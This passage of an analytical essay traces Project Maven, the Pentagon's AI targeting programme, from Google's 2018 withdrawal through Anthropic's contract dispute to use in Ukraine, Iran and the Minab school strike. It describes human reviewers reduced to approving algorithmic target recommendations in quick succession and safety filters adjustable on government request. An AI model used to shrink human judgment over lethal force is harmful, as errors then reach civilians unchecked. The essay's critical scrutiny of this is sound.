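"Non-offensive" is also a doubtful description. A detector draws the same box around a truck whether an analyst adds it to a spreadsheet or passes it to someone planning a strike. The Center for Public Integrity's sources said that the algorithms neither selected targets nor ordered strikes. That may well be true, but the algorithms still contributed to both. Manson later found that Cukor and his backers had intended from the start to use AI for targeting. The protesters couldn't have proved that in 2018, but their view of the project's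 direction was more accurate than Google's statement.

On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract. Employees had asked the company to cancel it, but Google continued the work until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019. Less than a week after the announcement, Google published a set of AI principles. It said it would not build weapons, or any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others to do so. It also ruled out surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms. The wording still allowed a company to argue that a tool for sorting video has some other principal purpose, and Google had never promised to refuse all military work.

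### What Google's departure changed

People inside the Pentagon were angry, and some called Google unpatriotic because it was still pursuing business in China. A memo that circulated among about 50 officials on 28 June read, "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative," according to the Center for Public Integrity. The department started its new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center on humanitarian work, including disaster relief, and asked an advisory board to draw up ethical principles with help from critics. Allen had written in December that the military would need safeguards to keep its use of AI in line with national values, and losing Google pushed the department to start work on them.

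Chris Lynch, who recruited technologists for the Pentagon, thought the protesters had misunderstood their choice. He argued that the military would use AI anyway, and that if they refused to help, less capable people would do the work and their mistakes could put soldiers in danger. The work did continue, as he predicted. More than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over, and Amazon and Microsoft later provided technology for Maven. But people who think the work is wrong aren't obliged to do it just because others will.

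Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who made a stronger accusation. An American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul during the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan, and the team member said they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. He offers no way to check this. The strike took place more than two years after Google's contract ended, and the team still had Google's algorithms after that. Another company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. If a supplier's departure caused a delay, Apple may deserve as much blame as Google.

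Google did not fully separate from Project Maven. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved this. Meanwhile ECS Federal, the company through which Google had worked, won three more Maven contracts. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that one of them was worth $142 million and that the government had deleted its public record.

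### Google comes back

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. In late April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. According to the agreement, the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan (2026), for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon, and that Google must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

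Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when it leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand, a quarter of the number in 2018. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said the protest was weaker because layoffs had made people more cautious and because Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. The news had spread through such channels in 2018. This time, one researcher said, many employees didn't know that Google had signed anything. Google's rivals had also accepted similar terms, so a refusal would have done less to keep AI out of the military.

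Google still turns down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that respond to voice commands. Google cited a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg suggest that an internal ethics review led to the decision, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried to write its limits into its contract, and suffered far greater consequences than Google did for leaving Maven. It accepted military work, and even entered the drone-swarm contest, but prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic allow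 all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March he declared Claude a supply chain risk and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a judge in California found in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion 2–1 under a procurement security law. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

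## From counting objects to finding targets

Allen thought Maven had avoided controversy by taking on a dull task. If software miscounts the cars on a road, the error puts a wrong number in a spreadsheet but doesn't kill anyone. He expected Maven's successors to cause the kind of dispute that Anthropic and the Pentagon later had over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

He also explains why counting objects might not remain a dull task. Under the laws of war, soldiers may attack a civilian only while that person is taking a direct part in the fighting, and drone video can help them judge whether someone is. Suppose software records that two trucks and six men arrive at the same house every night for a week. A traffic researcher would treat this as a count, but an officer who suspects that the house is a bomb workshop would see a reason to attack, and it would then matter a great deal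 whether two of the six men were really children.

How much is at stake therefore depends on who receives the count, and Allen mentions no rule against giving it to people planning strikes. Robert Work's memo asked for "actionable intelligence", which suggests he wanted someone to act on the intelligence.

### What Maven's founders wanted

The academics who supported Google's employees in 2018 thought that sorting drone video was already part of targeting. The United States was using such video for "signature strikes", in which it attacked people because of how they behaved, without knowing who they were. The academics argued that software that picked out people and vehicles would inform those decisions and could become a basis for weapons that chose their own targets.

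Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who helped write their letter, later argued in her research on Maven that a military can know precisely where a person is and still be wrong about who that person is. Better object detection doesn't correct that mistake. The strike on the farm labourers in Syria that Shabibi describes looks like an example, if the survivor's account is right. It took place in 2019, less than two years after Allen's article.

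Manson's reporting supports the critics about what the project's founders intended. One early idea, she told Jon Bateman in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), was a white dot on a digital map that an operator could click to get the coordinates for a strike. Work told her that he had always seen AI as a route to both "autonomy at rest", meaning software that identifies targets and matches weapons to them, and "autonomy on the move", meaning robots that cross the front line ahead of soldiers. Manson also told Hendrix that the team was trying from the beginning to put AI on drones, and perhaps even on missiles.

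Cukor sounded more modest in July 2017, when he said that AI would not be selecting targets any time soon and would complement the human operator. This was technically compatible with his plans, since software can suggest a target and leave the selection to a person. According to the Department of Defense, he also said in the same speech that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", which was a fairly clear hint at those plans. He probably wasn't lying, but his reassurance covered only the last step of targeting, and listeners could easily have thought it covered the earlier steps too.

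Manson spoke to most of these people years later, when Maven had become best known for targeting, and some may have remembered their early plans as bolder than they were. But that can't explain why Shanahan publicly mentioned targeting in May 2017.

Cukor also did not share Allen's preference for learning where failure does little harm. Manson writes that Cukor pushed the military to use barely tested systems in live wars because he believed this was the only way to improve them and to teach a new generation of fighters to trust them.

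### One large Maven instead of a hundred small ones

Allen expected the harder questions to arise as a hundred copycat projects applied Maven's approach to data other than drone video. The last area on his list is cyber operations, where he quotes Michael Rogers, then head of the National Security Agency, as saying that the use of AI was a matter of when, not if.

His list of data was about right. By 2018, according to Kraus, Maven's algorithms were analysing text, photographs, and video from security cameras and blimps. Satellite images followed in 2020, partly because satellites are harder for an enemy to shoot down or jam than drones. The algorithms now also run in American, British and Australian undersea sonar systems.

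Much of this growth, however, happened inside Maven. Palantir's pilot became the Maven Smart System, which now combines more than 150 data feeds and the work of more than 50 companies. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, as the Pentagon's AI chief says in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The department also has about 800 other AI projects, so the figure of a hundred may have been too low, but it isn't clear how many of those projects follow Maven's methods.

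The difference matters for safety because a shared platform can spread a bad record to everyone, while a bad record mostly stays in one office when a hundred offices each run their own small system.

Allen later co-wrote an explainer on the system for CSIS, in which he compared its users with a targeting cell rather than with analysts counting cars.

### From an Army trial to Ukraine

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. The system now puts radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications on one map, where computer vision marks possible targets. It can then identify the unit best placed to strike and propose a direction of attack and the munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise relevant documents.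 The system can also suggest targets and help staff rank them, as Albergotti reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

The corps first used it on a large scale after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. To adapt the detectors to snow and tanks, staff gathered more satellite images, called Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and had them retrained overnight on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv.

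By May the Americans were frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, each with a location, an elevation and a time. Kraus explains that they avoided the word "target", and made the locations slightly imprecise, so that the United States would not appear to be fighting Russia directly. On some days the corps sent 70 points with Maven's help, and on its busiest day it sent 267. Sometimes the Ukrainians moved to strike something within seconds of an American finding it.

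Maven clearly helped Ukraine attack Russian forces. The figure of 267 counts what the Americans sent, whether or not the Ukrainians hit it, and includes anything analysts would have found without AI. Manson told Hendrix that the software "still wasn't good enough" during this period, but the war gave its supporters a strong argument inside the Pentagon. NATO acquired its own version in spring 2025, and by October ten members were seeking to use the system for their national forces.

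### Thirteen thousand targets

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, and the number of Maven Smart System users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) and Manson's interviews. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping strike the 13,000 targets and called the result "magic on the battlefield".

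We can't tell from the totals alone how much of this was due to AI. Manson, who confirmed that the military was using both Maven and Claude, told Hendrix that the first day's total of a thousand "doesn't have to be because of AI". According to Albergotti's sources, the military had spent decades compiling lists of fixed targets in countries it might fight, and it used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving ones. With a long list and enough missiles, an air force can hit many buildings on the first day of a war without AI.

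According to The Decoder, earlier press accounts said Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson says the language models sped up the work that leads to a decision, rather than finding targets by computer vision. Both could be true if Claude was ranking or summarising targets already on the lists, though "suggesting" would then overstate its role.

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, gave Manson estimates of how many targets the United States could hit in a day. Computer vision had raised the number from under 100 to 1,000, and language models had raised it to 5,000. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is only about 340 a day, so for most of the campaign something other than the speed of the software must have limited the number of strikes, perhaps the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets.

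The speed of the steps leading up to an attack may be the wrong thing to measure. In April, Manson noted that the United States had not achieved its goals in Iran despite all the targets it had struck.

### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Maven's defenders answer many of these worries by saying that a person still decides. Manson agrees that commanders make the final decision to strike, but she points out that military leaders often promise to always keep a human in the loop, while official policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person who merely supervises the software might meet that requirement.

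In 2023 and 2024, the people developing the Maven Smart System showed her how their decision cycle was changing. People acted at six points in the cycle. Computers were taking over three of them, and at a fourth the person was becoming a supervisor.

One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Gen. Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, told Manson that eventually "all this stuff will become automated."

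A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once. If 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock, each target could get almost half an hour, or a little under six minutes at 5,000 targets a day. Without knowing the number of reviewers, nobody can tell from the total whether they were careful. Manson wants the military to disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target.

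More time would not help much if the reviewer sees only what the system shows. Even a conscientious reviewer will usually approve a target if they check it against the same out-of-date record that produced it.

### The school in Minab

Something like this seems to have happened in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war, when missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March. At least one of the missiles was American, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By July the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or released the Pentagon's findings.

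The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed that it now had a playground, its own entrances, and walls separating it from the base. The database still listed the site as military, although an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019. According to the Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets.

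In March, Albergotti's unnamed sources blamed the error on people, not AI. They said human analysts had made the target list, and thought that software comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the mistake. An internet search could also have found the school.

Later reports described a larger role for Maven. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg story on the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike, in which officials blamed old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final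 decision. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Most likely, people left a false record in the database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and other people approved it. That sequence would reconcile these accounts, but the evidence that Maven made the recommendation is second-hand. The site might well have been on the first day's list without Maven, since the record was years old. In October, Hegseth's advisers were holding back the almost finished report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which also relies on Bloomberg.

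Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is a reasonable response to a failure to notice a playground, but it would help only if, besides searching the old database faster, the software also checked new images and outside sources.

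### Fewer mistakes, or more strikes?

Cukor wanted AI to reduce accidental killings of civilians, allies and American soldiers by US forces. A senior member of his team, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "[a]n algorithm would never have taken that shot" and that the machine "can't be worse than a human". But Maven was less accurate than human analysts at identifying objects, at about 60 percent against 84 percent, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times reported.

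The better argument is that software and people together might notice a civilian whom either would miss alone. Kraus rightly finds this plausible, but says more efficient targeting could also lead commanders to order more strikes. If one strike in 100 hits the wrong people, a military that makes 100 strikes a day makes one such mistake a day. If it increases to 1,000 strikes a day, it has to cut the error rate to one in 1,000 to keep the daily number of mistakes the same.

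So far there is little evidence that Maven has cut errors by nearly that much. Shabibi's analysis of its early use in Somalia found no sign that AI had reduced civilian harm. The analysis can't show that AI caused the harm either, because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified.

### The race with Russia and China

Allen supported going ahead despite the risks because, he wrote, Russia and China were "racing to adapt AI for espionage and warfare". But because so much AI research is public, he expected any American lead to be much shorter than the nearly four decades that stealth and precision weapons had provided.

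That is a good argument for keeping up but a weaker one for hurrying, because a lead that rivals can soon copy is worth less than one that lasts 40 years.

Manson suspects that American officials exaggerated the race a little to win support for their own plans, since US documents discussed military AI before Chinese ones did. Bateman, who was working for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff when Maven began, said that the United States often fears what an adversary might build and then fields it first. When Cukor announced in July 2017 that "[w]e are in an AI arms race", he gave the example of competition between big internet companies. Still, the worry had some basis, since Manson also thinks that China can develop new technology faster than the United States.

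Allen's comparison with stealth also leaves out labelled data, which spreads much less easily than published research. Anyone can read how to train a detector, but it needs pictures of Chinese destroyers to recognise one. The Pentagon has collected a huge store of these pictures for drones that might one day defend Taiwan, and in 2025 officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise such a ship. Getting the algorithms to work on different companies' drones went badly, and sea spray on a lens could make the algorithms lose track of a vessel.

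Manson reports that the United States also has at least two highly secret systems, one in the air and one on the water, that could find, select and kill targets entirely on their own. Officials told her that they would accept more risk from such weapons at sea than in a city, because a missed shot would hit water instead of civilians. This reasoning applies Allen's low-stakes argument to weapons, and it depends on all fishing boats having had time to leave the area. In one test, an autonomous boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode while another boat was towing it, overturned that boat, and moved towards the captain in the water.
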